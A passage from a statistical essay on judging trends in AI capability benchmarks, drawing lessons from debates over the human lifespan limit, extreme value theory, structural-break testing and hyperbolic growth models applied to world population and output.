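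Jeanne Calment, a French woman who died in 1997 at the age of 122, also had a large influence on the result. She lived about seven and a half years past the supposed plateau, and she died near the start of the later period, so her death tilted the fitted line downwards. The line falls by 0.28 years per year, and her death accounts for about 0.18 of that.

Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, tested Jeanne Calment's influence on the trend with records from another organisation, the Gerontology Research Group. The oldest age at death each year fell significantly after 1995 (p = 0.03), but without Calment there was no significant decline (p = 0.9). The second-oldest and lower-ranked ages at death had risen since 1995, and these series are more useful for finding a trend because they are much less noisy.

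Newman and Easteal also found that the database Dong and colleagues used had no French or American deaths after 2003. Those two countries were home to 62% of the verified supercentenarians alive in 2007, so the sample shrank just when the maximum seemed to fall.

Dong and colleagues also argued that improvements in survival were largest at around age 100 and then dropped off. Their data apparently gave survivors per 100,000 people, rounded to whole numbers, so many entries for very old ages were zero. Zero has no logarithm, and Newman and Easteal say that Dong and colleagues treated each of those entries as one survivor. The drop-off disappears when the rounded zeros are left out. Five groups of scientists published formal rebuttals of the original paper, according to *Evidence for Human Lifespan Limit Contested* (Kwon, 2017).

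Newman and Easteal's own estimate of the limit has problems too. They extrapolated the rise in the risk of death with age until it reached 100%, and got a limit that has been rising since about 1956 and has at times exceeded 125 years. In a review published with their article, James Vaupel and José Manuel Aburto called this extrapolation arbitrary, because the yearly risk of death seems to level off at about 50% in extreme old age.

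Two other reviewers, Michael Rose and Laurence Mueller, doubted that anyone could estimate a limit for a whole species from the deaths in one population. They used survival data from 20 groups of fruit flies to predict the maximum lifespans of 20 related groups that had evolved separately. Most of the actual maximums were well above the predictions, and the two sets of numbers were uncorrelated.

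### How the number of people affects the record

The oldest age at death depends on how many people reach old age in the first place. Suppose that after 110 there is no limit and the risk of death stays constant, with an average of σ years left to live. The expected age of the longest-lived person can then be worked out:

1. If n people turn 110, the average wait until the first death is σ/n, because n people are at risk.
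2. The average wait for the next death is σ/(n − 1), and so on. The last survivor lives another σ years on average.
3. The expected maximum is therefore 110 + σ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n).

With a σ of 1.44 years, which gives an even chance of surviving each year, the results are:

| People reaching 110 | Expected age of the longest-lived |
|---|---|
| 10 | 114.2 |
| 20 | 115.2 |
| 40 | 116.2 |
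| 100 | 117.5 |
| 1,000 | 120.8 |

Dong and colleagues' data averaged 14 deaths a year over the whole period. A steady 20 deaths a year would produce a plateau at about 115 even if human lifespan had no limit, so the plateau they found is not evidence of a limit.

The maximum also rises by only about one year with each doubling of the number of people, so records become rarer over time unless the population grows quickly or old people become healthier. Calment's record could have stood for its 29 years even without a ceiling. With a constant risk of death, only about 1 in 5,700 people who reach 110 would live as long as she did. If 100 people with verified ages reached 110 every year, someone would match her about once in 57 years.

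### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for the largest or smallest values in a data set. One of its main results is that, for most common distributions, the values above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. An analyst can therefore study the lifespans of the oldest people without modeling when everyone else dies.

If u is the threshold age, the chance that someone who reaches u lives at least x more years is

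P(x) = (1 + ξ × x/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets how quickly the chance falls just above the threshold. The shape ξ determines what happens further out. When ξ is exactly 0, the formula becomes

P(x) = e^(−x/σ)

which is the case of a constant risk of death. The yearly death rate x years after the threshold is 1/(σ + ξx). If ξ is negative, this rate grows with age and becomes infinite when x reaches σ/|ξ|, so nobody can live past

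endpoint = u + σ/|ξ|

With a threshold of 110 years, a scale of 1.44 years and a shape of −0.1, the endpoint is 110 + 1.44/0.1, or 124.4 years. With a shape of 0 there is no endpoint, but the chance that someone who reaches 110 lives to 125 is e^(−15/1.44), or about 1 in 33,000.

| Shape ξ | Endpoint | Chance of reaching 115 from 110 | Chance of reaching 120 | Chance of reaching 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
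| −0.10 | 124.4 | 1 in 71 | 1 in 141,000 | None |
| −0.05 | 138.8 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 0 | None | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| +0.10 | None | 1 in 20 | 1 in 195 | 1 in 1,300 |

The curves separate clearly only at ages that almost nobody reaches. Out of 100 people aged 110, we would expect about three to reach 115 if there is no limit and between one and two if the limit is 124.4. That difference is far too small to show whether there is a limit.

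*Human life is unlimited* (Rootzén and Zholud, 2017) applied the theory to supercentenarians. It found no sign that the death rate rises after age 110, and therefore no sign of a limit, according to *Human mortality at extreme age* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021), which Rootzén and Zholud co-wrote. The 2017 paper also found no differences between men and women, or between Japan, the US and Europe, although its sample was too small to rule them out.

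Belzile and colleagues then used larger databases, including one covering everyone in Italy who was at least 105 at some point between 2009 and 2015. The Italian estimates show how much the choice of threshold matters. The endpoints in the last column are approximate because they are calculated from rounded estimates of scale and shape.

| Threshold age | People | Estimated shape (standard error) | p-value for a shape of 0 | Implied endpoint |
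|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 3,836 | −0.05 (0.02) | 0.04 | 138 |
| 106 | 1,874 | −0.07 (0.03) | 0.01 | 130 |
| 107 | 947 | −0.02 (0.04) | 0.70 | 180 |
| 108 | 415 | −0.01 (0.06) | 0.82 | 255 |
| 110 | 88 | +0.12 (0.17) | 0.44 | None |

An analyst who set the threshold at age 105 or 106 would report a statistically significant limit on lifespan. Belzile and colleagues think this is a mistake, because the death rate is still rising at those ages and seems to level off at around 107 or 108. Extrapolating the earlier rise produces a limit that deaths at older ages don't support. The researchers suspect that the same problem affects a Dutch study that reported a finite limit and a Japanese study that put the limit at 123. But a higher threshold leaves fewer people in the sample, which increases the standard error, so analysts usually choose the lowest threshold above which the estimates stop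 changing.

The analysis also has to account for how people got into the database and whether they had died by the time data collection ended. Some of the Italians were still alive then, including the oldest person in the sample. Leaving them out, or counting their age at that point as their age at death, would make long lives look rarer than they are. Belzile and colleagues instead recorded that these people had lived to at least that age.

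In the combined Italian, French and international data, a person over 108 has an estimated 49% chance of surviving another year. The test for an upper limit on lifespan would detect a limit at 125 about 99% of the time, at 130 about 88% and at 135 about 72%. The test found no limit, so one much below 130 is unlikely, but one at 140 or 150 would fit the data well. A person aged 110 has about a 1 in a million chance of reaching 130, roughly the chance of getting heads 20 times in a row.

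In *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* (2018), Dong, Milholland and Vijg objected that Rootzén and Zholud had assumed their conclusion by choosing a constant death rate as the null hypothesis. This is a fair criticism of the claim that life is unlimited, since failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't prove it. It is a much weaker objection to Belzile and colleagues' claim that a limit below 130 is implausible, because they checked how often their test would have detected one. Even that claim depends on the death rate having levelled off, which other researchers still dispute, according to *Modelling the age distribution of longevity leaders*.

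The disagreement matters little for short-term forecasts, because hardly anyone will live past 120 in the next few years, whether the limit is 135 or there is none.

### Which methods carry over to AI

Extreme value theory assumes that all the observations come from the same stable process. This seems roughly true of people over 108, since Belzile and colleagues found little difference between countries or birth years. It isn't true of AI models, because developers change their training methods, increase their budgets and build on what they learned from earlier models. GPT-6 Astra therefore came from a different process than GPT-4 did. An endpoint fitted to the ECI scores of models up to 2024 would at best estimate the highest score that the methods and budgets of those years could achieve. It would probably fail for later models, just as Rose and Mueller's predictions failed for the fruit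 flies that had evolved separately.

Sports records have this problem whenever the equipment changes. Swimmers set 43 world records at the 2009 world championships, many of them in polyurethane suits that the sport's governing body banned the following year. A limit calculated from earlier swimmers' times would have applied to swimming without those suits.

The theory does suit repeated attempts by one model at one task. Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times on an engineering problem and keeps the best design. If the scores above a high threshold have a shape of 0 and a scale of 2 points, running it 10,000 times instead would improve the best score by about 2 × ln(10), or 4.6 points. If the shape were clearly negative, each further tenfold increase in attempts would bring a smaller gain, and the endpoint would be an estimate of the best score the model could reach through repeated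 attempts.

Counting attempts is worthwhile for frontier series too, because companies that release more models have more chances to set a record. For the ECI, the effect is probably small. If the scores of leading models released at about the same time have a scale of 2 points, doubling the number of releases would raise the best score by about 1.4 points, or five weeks of progress at the current rate. That increase could not explain a lasting doubling of the rate of progress. The number of releases could matter more on a benchmark where progress is slow and scores vary a lot from run to run.

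When an analyst refits a supposed plateau, the most useful model to leave out is the record-setter near the start. An exceptional result there makes everything after it look like a decline, as Calment's lifespan did in the longevity trend. The analyst can also check the second- and third-best models at each date, since a real slowdown should eventually show up in their scores too.

Analysts can also borrow the method used for people who were still alive when the data ended. For example, when fitting a trend, they can treat METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview as a lower bound instead of as exactly 16 hours.

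The most useful lesson from life expectancy may be to look at where the gains come from. In 2002 the record still looked like a straight line, but Oeppen and Vaupel already knew that most of the gains before 1950 came from fewer deaths among the young, and that later gains came mainly from people over 65. Anyone who noticed that child deaths were close to zero could have predicted slower growth without fitting a curve to total life expectancy. For AI, the equivalent is to work out how much recent progress came from sources that cannot keep growing at the same rate, such as spending on computing power.

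## Testing whether a trend has broken upward

A chart that seems to steepen isn't yet evidence of faster progress, because noise can produce the same bend. A structural-break test compares one trend line through the whole series with two lines, one before some date and one after, which may or may not join at that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test is whether they improve the fit by more than noise would. The result depends heavily on how the analyst chose the date.

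### A break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test in 1960 for cases where the analyst knows beforehand when the break should have happened. It has three steps:

1. Fit one straight line to all n points and add up the squared errors. Call the total S₁.
2. Fit one line to the points before the date and another to the points after it, and add up the squared errors from both. Call this total S₂.
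3. Calculate

F = ((S₁ − S₂)/2) / (S₂/(n − 4))

The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra parameter, since the second line adds a starting value and a slope. The bottom is the typical squared error that remains. It uses n − 4 because the two lines have four parameters. If the trend never changed and the errors are independent, F is usually close to 1.

Suppose an analyst has scores for 17 models, with an S₁ of 23 and an S₂ of 13. The improvement is 10/2, or 5, and the remaining error is 13/13, or 1, so F is 5. With 17 points and no break, F would exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time. An F of 5 is above that threshold, with a p-value of 0.02, so the analyst rejects the Chow test's hypothesis of no break.

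This p-value is valid only if the analyst would have tested the same date whatever the data looked like. Dong and colleagues' choice of 1995 in the longevity data fails this condition.

### Searching for the date

Now suppose the analyst had no break date in mind and tried all 12 ways to split the series of 17 models that leave at least three models on each side. The largest F was 5. Even in a series with no break, the best of 12 attempts will often look impressive, so the p-value of 0.02 no longer applies.

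The correct threshold isn't obvious, because a series without a break has no break date to estimate. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how the largest F behaves in this situation. The table gives the 5% thresholds for a test with two extra parameters, converted from the corrected figures that Andrews (2003) published under the same title:

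| Dates the analyst searches | 5% threshold for F |
|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.0 |
| Middle 6% of the record | 3.9 |
| Middle 20% | 4.6 |
| Middle 70% | 5.9 |
| Middle 90% | 6.4 |

These thresholds assume a large amount of data. With only 17 points, the threshold for a fixed date rises from 3.0 to 3.8. Analysts who search for the break date but keep the threshold of 3.0 have a false-positive rate of slightly more than 10%, even if they search only the middle 6% of the record. Searching the middle 70% raises the rate to between 35% and 40%.

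The analyst's F of 5 is below the corrected test's threshold of 5.9, so the test does not detect a break. The same 17 scores show a significant break only if the analyst fixed the date in advance.

Andrews's thresholds also assume that the model contains no time trend, so they are only a rough guide for trend lines through a few AI models. A safer method is to simulate the whole search:

1. Fit a single line and save the errors.
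2. Create an artificial series by adding randomly drawn errors back to that line. This series has no break.
3. Run the full search on it and record the largest F.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as high as the real one.

In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to series that may have broken more than once. The analyst looks for one break, then tests each resulting segment for another, using thresholds that rise with the number of segments searched.

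### Two measures of the same AI models

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used this kind of simulation in *TasteVal* to test for a break in AI models' research skills. Their benchmark measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results on eight machine-learning problems. The model being tested proposes experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports back. Each run may use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each problem became the expert baseline.

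Jaffe and Sherburn scored the models in two ways. The compute multiplier compares how much chip time a model and the expert need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares only the final scores, so a model that gets halfway from a naive solution's score to the expert's has a multiplier of 0.5.

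They searched for a break in each measure, using the 17 models that were at or near the frontier when they came out. For both measures the largest F was at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Largest F | p-value if the date had been fixed | p-value corrected for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 26.5 | 0.00003 | below 0.001 |
| Performance multiplier | 7.2 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

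The third column isn't in the paper but follows from the F values. Someone who ignored the search would have reported a significant break in final scores too, with a p-value of 0.008 instead of the corrected 0.12. The corrected value also implies that the 5% threshold for these 17 models was above 7.2, compared with Andrews's 5.9.

The break in the compute multiplier is large. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3.0 months afterwards (1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

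It may seem strange that the same runs can speed up fivefold by one measure and not at all by the other. Three of the models show how this happens:

| Model | Release | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Final scores slightly more than doubled over each of the two intervals, while the compute multiplier rose about 4-fold over the first and 19-fold over the second. This is probably because scores improve slowly towards the end of a run. If the expert gains very little in the last 20 hours, a model that finishes slightly ahead will have passed the expert's final score long before the end, and its compute multiplier will be much higher than 1. Steady gains in final scores can therefore produce accelerating gains in the compute multiplier,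 so here too the verdict depends on the scale used.

The compute multiplier is still the better measure for someone who wants to know how much chip time AI researchers would save.

The final scores also don't rule out a change. Their largest F fell on the same date, and only six of the 17 models came out before then. With so few early models, the test could easily miss a moderate speed-up, so "no significant break" is more accurate than the abstract's "no acceleration".

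### Choosing between one line and two with BIC

Segmented regression searches for a date in a similar way but usually makes the two lines meet at that date. Epoch AI used it in the analysis that found a break in the ECI. Epoch took the 17 models that had set a record between December 2021 and December 2025, tried 5,000 possible dates, and kept the one with the smallest total squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, and the slope was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

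Epoch AI compared the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of the two fits to test whether the bend improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The straight line scored 50.4 and the bent line 47.0, where lower is better. If both were equally plausible beforehand, this gap corresponds to odds of between 5 and 6 to 1 in favour of the bend.

BIC penalizes the break date as if it were an ordinary parameter, which is too small a penalty for a date chosen from 5,000 candidates. With 17 evenly spaced points and independent errors, a standard approximation suggests that choosing the model with the lower BIC would find a bend in a straight trend about one time in seven. A lower BIC is therefore weaker evidence of a bend than a p-value below 0.05.

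The ECI's bend also passes the stricter test, but narrowly. Epoch AI's figures imply an F-statistic of about 10 for the change in slope. The p-value would be about 0.007 if the break date had been fixed in advance. Allowing for the search for that date raises it to roughly 0.03, again assuming independent errors.

Epoch AI compared the bent line only with a straight one. A curve that steepened gradually would also fit the data better than a straight line, so the result is evidence that progress sped up, but not that it sped up suddenly.

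### Predicting models that the curve has not seen

Another way to avoid unfairly favoring a flexible curve is to test how well it predicts new data. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves this way: a single straight line, a line with a bend chosen by BIC, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, and five smooth curves that steepen at different rates.

It used expanding windows. For the ECI, the procedure was as follows:

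1. Fit each curve to the data up to June 2024.
2. Predict the scores of later models and record the errors.
3. Add the next model to the data, refit the curves and predict again.
4. Repeat until the data run out, then compare the average errors.

Epoch AI chose errors over the following six months as its main criterion before comparing the curves. It did the same for three other measures:

| Measure | First forecast uses data up to | Best description |
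|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Separate lines |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | January 2024 | Separate lines |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Separate lines |
| Index based on WeirdML | January 2025 | One straight line |

On the first three measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves fit the data nearly as well, so the data support an acceleration but don't determine its shape.

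Under the two-line description, a frontier series can also bend when neither group of models has changed pace. The best score follows the slower-improving group until the faster-improving one overtakes it, so the series bends where the two lines cross.

WeirdML could be a real exception. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

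The agreement among the other three measures is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because several of the mathematics benchmarks are also part of the ECI and all three measures cover many of the same models. All three also lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models more easily.

Held-out prediction tests a curve on unseen scores, but the curve's design can still benefit from hindsight. Epoch AI included a separate curve for reasoning models after those models had become successful, and a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to do that. A fairer test is whether that curve keeps predicting better than the others on models released after April 2026.

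### How often an alarm is false

The best way to measure how often a detector errs is to run it on artificial data where you already know whether the pace increased. Ho and colleagues did this for their detector, which reports an acceleration only if the pace at least doubles.

Researchers simulated AI models whose capabilities rose steadily and then, in some simulations, suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the simulated benchmarks. The detector used only these scores, so it had to estimate capabilities before checking for an acceleration, as analysts do with real models.

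With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference to detection time.

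The detector also reported accelerations in simulations with a constant pace. Its false-positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Detecting a change within two or three months of a break means relying on only a few new record-holders, and a line through so few points can easily be twice as steep as the old trend by chance. Waiting two years, as in the worked forecast, avoids most of these false alarms.

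Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change our minds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (power / false-positive rate)

Suppose that we gave an acceleration a 10% chance before running the test, or odds of 1 to 9. If the detector has a power of 95% and a false-positive rate of 38%, the alarm multiplies the odds by 2.5. They become 2.5 to 9, which is a probability of 22%. The table gives the result for other starting points, always with a power of 95%:

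| Probability before | False-positive rate 5% | 14% | 38% | 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 43% | 22% | 16% |
| 30% | 89% | 74% | 52% | 43% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% | 71% | 64% |

At the average false-positive rate, a sceptic should remain sceptical after an alarm, though less confident. The absence of an alarm is more informative. With the same 95% power and a 38% false-positive rate, finding nothing lowers a 30% probability of an upward break to about 3%, but only once enough time has passed for the detector to reach that power.

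Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems right. The method's false-positive rate could also be higher in practice than in the simulations, where each model's error was independent.

On the real data, the ratio was 1.95, just short of the cut-off of 2, and it dropped to about 1.7 when the researchers added the sparse data from before 2023. Epoch AI's later analysis put the ratio at 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. That interval supports some acceleration but is too wide to show whether the true ratio is above or below 2. BIC favoured a bend even though the detector didn't trigger, because BIC tests for any change in slope, while the detector tests for a doubling.

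### Too few early models

A break test compares two slopes, so it is only as reliable as the worse estimate. In the ECI analysis, six of the 17 record-holders came out before April 2024. Four of them came out between December 2021 and March 2022, followed by GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024.

The three oldest models (Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG) have 90% intervals at least 27 points wide, or more than three years of progress at the old pace. Without them, a line through the other three rises by about 4 points a year instead of 8, which makes the break look larger. The weakness of the early data is therefore more reason to doubt the size of the acceleration than its direction.

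The simplest check is to leave out one model at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. Jaffe and Sherburn went further by leaving out the two newest models and resampling the problems and runs. A break still appeared in 82% of the resampled data sets, compared with at least 91% in their other checks.

### Frontier selection

A frontier series can speed up even when the technology doesn't, because companies release models more often. Suppose the technology improves by a steady 14 points a year and an analyst records the best available score every day. The best public model is on average six months behind the technology if there is one release a year, and about two weeks behind if there is one a month. Moving from yearly to monthly releases therefore adds about five and a half months of progress, or 6.4 points, to the recorded scores. If the change happens within a year, the recorded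 scores will rise by about 20 points that year instead of 14.

The extra gain disappears once releases settle into the new schedule, so one sign of this fault is a burst of growth that doesn't last. Another is a break that depends on how the analyst prepared the data. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI repeated the comparison with four versions of each series. One contained only record-setting models, another the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two gave the best score for every day. In one of the daily versions, straight lines connected the records, which prevents a faster release schedule from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

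### Errors that carry over

Most break tests assume that each model's distance from the trend line is independent of the last one's. If one team's breakthrough improves every later model, long runs of models can fall on the same side of the line, and a test can wrongly detect a change in slope. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, report that tests with Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when a series is highly persistent or its noise changes over time. They propose simulated thresholds that allow for both.

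The ECI may have both problems. Its noise has certainly changed, since the 90% interval in Epoch AI's break analysis is 18 points wide for GPT-4 but only 7 for Gemini 3 Pro.

An analyst can check how much persistence matters by testing the quarterly gains instead of the scores. If shocks accumulate, as in a random walk with drift, each gain is separate evidence about the pace. Gains averaged 2.0 points a quarter up to March 2024, with a typical shock of 3.7 points, and 3.9 points a quarter over the next seven quarters, with a typical shock of 2.5 points. The difference between the averages has a standard error of 1.5 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.2. Correcting for the choice of date would raise the p-value.

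The evidence for a break in the ECI is therefore fairly strong if errors are independent and weak if they accumulate. More data from recent years would help only a little, because the estimate of the old pace alone has a standard error of about 5 points a year. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) counts tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends as one of the field's three major innovations of the preceding 15 years, but such tests need far more than 17 data points to work well.

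### Repeated looks at growing data

AI companies release new models every few weeks, and someone can rerun a break test after each one. Every new look is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose an analyst tests a growing data set after each equal batch of new observations, always with a 5% threshold, and stops at the first significant result. The false-positive rate rises as follows:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
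|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

These rates apply to a test of an average that doesn't search for a break date. They rise more slowly than they would if each look used only new data, because every look reuses the earlier observations. The usual remedy is to set the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. With five planned looks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

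A result that comes and goes as data arrive is a sign of this problem. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* reports mixed evidence that Canada's productivity trend had slowed since 1990. The conclusions varied considerably from year to year as statisticians revised the data and added observations from after the supposed breaks. Someone who published only in the years with a significant result would have badly misled readers.

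The same thing can happen when each analyst tests only once. If 20 people each test a different benchmark and only those who find a break write about it, readers will see an acceleration even if there was none. Analysts can protect against both problems by publishing a plan that names the series, the test and the date on which they will judge the result.

### Unstable break dates

A test can give good evidence that the pace changed without dating the change precisely. Epoch AI's best estimate for the ECI's break is a single day in April 2024, but the 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024. In a resampling of METR's time horizons that repeatedly left out some models, half the estimated dates fell between February and May 2024, but the central 90% ran from January 2023 to May 2024. Epoch AI's own analysis of METR's data put the break in October 2024. These differences matter to anyone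 trying to link the break to a particular invention, since the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024.

In *TasteVal*, the break fell on the release of GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the resampled data sets. It fell on GPT-5.4 in another 20% and on other models from around the same time in most of the rest. Jaffe and Sherburn let the date vary when they calculated the interval for the new doubling time, which gave 1.7–5.0 months. Treating the date as known would have narrowed the interval to 2.3–4.8 months, which is more precise than the data justify.

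The estimate of the new pace was more stable than the estimate of its start date. When Jaffe and Sherburn changed the reference models, dropped the newest models or forced the two lines to meet, the median estimate of the doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. A forecaster can therefore use the recent pace without knowing exactly when it began, as long as the forecast includes the full range of uncertainty.

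## Testing whether growth feeds on itself

A break test can show that growth has sped up, but not whether it will speed up again. An invention might raise the rate of progress once, after which the rate stays level. Alternatively, each advance might help researchers reach the next one sooner, so the rate keeps rising. Both explanations can fit the same past data, but they lead to very different forecasts.

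World population once seemed to be a clear case of growth that feeds on itself. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. A month before that date, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

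### When the population left the curve

The fitted curve was

population in billions = 179 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

It had a plausible mechanism behind it. More people have more ideas, and better farming and medicine allow more people to survive. The table compares the curve with what happened:

| Year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions | Curve's yearly growth over the next decade | Actual yearly growth |
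|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | | |

The population stayed above the curve for more than thirty years and fell below it only in the mid-1990s. Anyone who checked only the level in 1990 would have thought the forecast slightly too cautious. The growth rate showed much earlier that the forecast was failing. The curve required the rate to keep rising, but it peaked in the 1960s and has fallen in every decade since.

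The feedback loop broke because people in richer countries had fewer children. A larger population still produced more ideas, but more ideas no longer led to more births. Forecasters could not have seen this in the previous two thousand years of data, because most of the change came after 1960. Extending a hyperbola therefore assumes that every link in the loop will keep working under conditions nobody has seen yet.

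### Does the growth rate rise with the level?

The population example suggests a direct test. Divide the yearly gain of a series y by its level to get the growth rate, and check whether this rate rises as the level does. The simplest form of growth that feeds on itself is

growth rate = a × y^ε

If ε is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If ε is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the level doubles. To estimate ε, an analyst plots the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of the level and measures the slope.

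The exponent and the current growth rate g also determine when the curve reaches infinity:

1. The formula implies that dy/dt = a × y^(1+ε).
2. The quantity y^(−ε) then falls at a constant rate of ε × a.
3. The level y becomes infinite when y^(−ε) reaches zero, which takes a time of y^(−ε)/(ε × a).
4. Because g = a × y^ε, this time equals 1/(ε × g).

For von Foerster's curve, ε is about 1.01 and the growth rate in 1960 was 1.48%. The remaining time was therefore 1/(1.01 × 0.0148), or about 67 years. For a series that now grows at a continuous rate of 10% a year, the results are:

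| ε | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Never |
| 0.1 | 93% | 100 |
| 0.4 | 76% | 25 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 |

Halving the estimate of ε doubles the remaining time. If the margin of error for ε includes 0, the range of possible dates has no upper limit.

A one-time rise in the growth rate can produce a false positive in this test. Suppose a series grows by 5% a year until some date and by 10% afterwards. Its ε is 0 in both periods, but a line fitted to all the points slopes upward because the faster growth came at higher levels. The analyst therefore has to check whether the growth rate also rises with the level within the later period.

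A positive slope also doesn't guarantee that y will reach infinity in a finite time. If the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of y, growth is faster than exponential, but y is finite at every date. An analyst would measure a positive ε that slowly shrinks towards zero. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that researchers have neglected this class of growth.

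The series also needs a true zero, because ε depends on where the scale puts zero. Jafari and colleagues propose measuring an exponent p, which equals ε + 1. If a score stands at 10 and has a p of 2, adding 100 to every value raises the measured p at that moment to 22. The test therefore suits people, money, hours or computing power much better than ECI points.

### Twelve thousand years of economic output

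David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) applied this kind of model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. Output suits the theory better than population because a rich society can invest in machines and research even if it has few children.

Roodman used a stochastic model, in which random shocks continually change the level of output. A shock that raises output also makes later growth faster. The model gives a probability distribution for the date when output becomes infinite, instead of a single date. When Roodman fitted it to estimates of output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the median date was 2047. He did not expect infinite output, and interpreted the result as a sign that economic growth is unstable and could either explode or collapse.

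However, the model's predictions from earlier data were too low for growth after the Industrial Revolution and too high for growth since about 1970. The model treats shocks as independent, so decades of errors in the same direction are evidence against it. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% a year in the 2010s, when it was several times larger. The recent data therefore fail the slope test, as they do for population.

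Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) questioned the earlier data too. Most of the ancient figures are little better than guesses. Published estimates of world population range from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BCE and from 5 to 20 million for 5000 BCE. If we take 200 million for the year 1, both of these histories fit within the ranges:

| | 10,000 BCE | 5000 BCE | Year 1 | Yearly growth, first period | Yearly growth, second period |
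|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth speeds up | 10 million | 10 million | 200 million | 0% | 0.06% |
| Growth slows down | 1 million | 20 million | 200 million | 0.06% | 0.05% |

Ancient output figures are even weaker evidence, because researchers mostly derive them from population estimates and an assumed standard of living.

Garfinkel also pointed out that a few separate increases in the growth rate could produce the same overall pattern. The rate may have been roughly constant for long stretches, then risen once with farming and again with industry. He found little good evidence that growth accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution.

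This alternative seems at least as plausible as a smooth hyperbola. If it's right, AI could still cause another step, but we couldn't calculate its date or size from the earlier ones. Roodman's forecast of 2047 depends on treating every step as part of one continuous process.

### A hyperbola for METR's time horizons

After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, an analyst claimed that a hyperbola fitted METR's time horizons better than an exponential did. The hyperbola had the form

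horizon = A / (T − t)^q

and in one version q was 2, which makes ε equal to 1/2. This version had a total squared error of 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential.

Another analyst checked the published code and found that the comparison was unfair. The code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in the horizons. When the second analyst fitted the exponential to the horizons as well, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The hyperbola also did worse when both curves were fitted to logarithms. The first analyst accepted the correction.

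Ge and colleagues' comparison of logistic and exponential curves had the same fault, which there made a ceiling look likely instead of an explosion. The corrected fits don't rule out acceleration, because a curve that grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity fitted about as well as the exponential.

The ECI's change of slope in April 2024 allows a better test, because we can treat the change as feedback and check what that would have predicted. Since the ECI has no true zero, we first convert it to time horizons:

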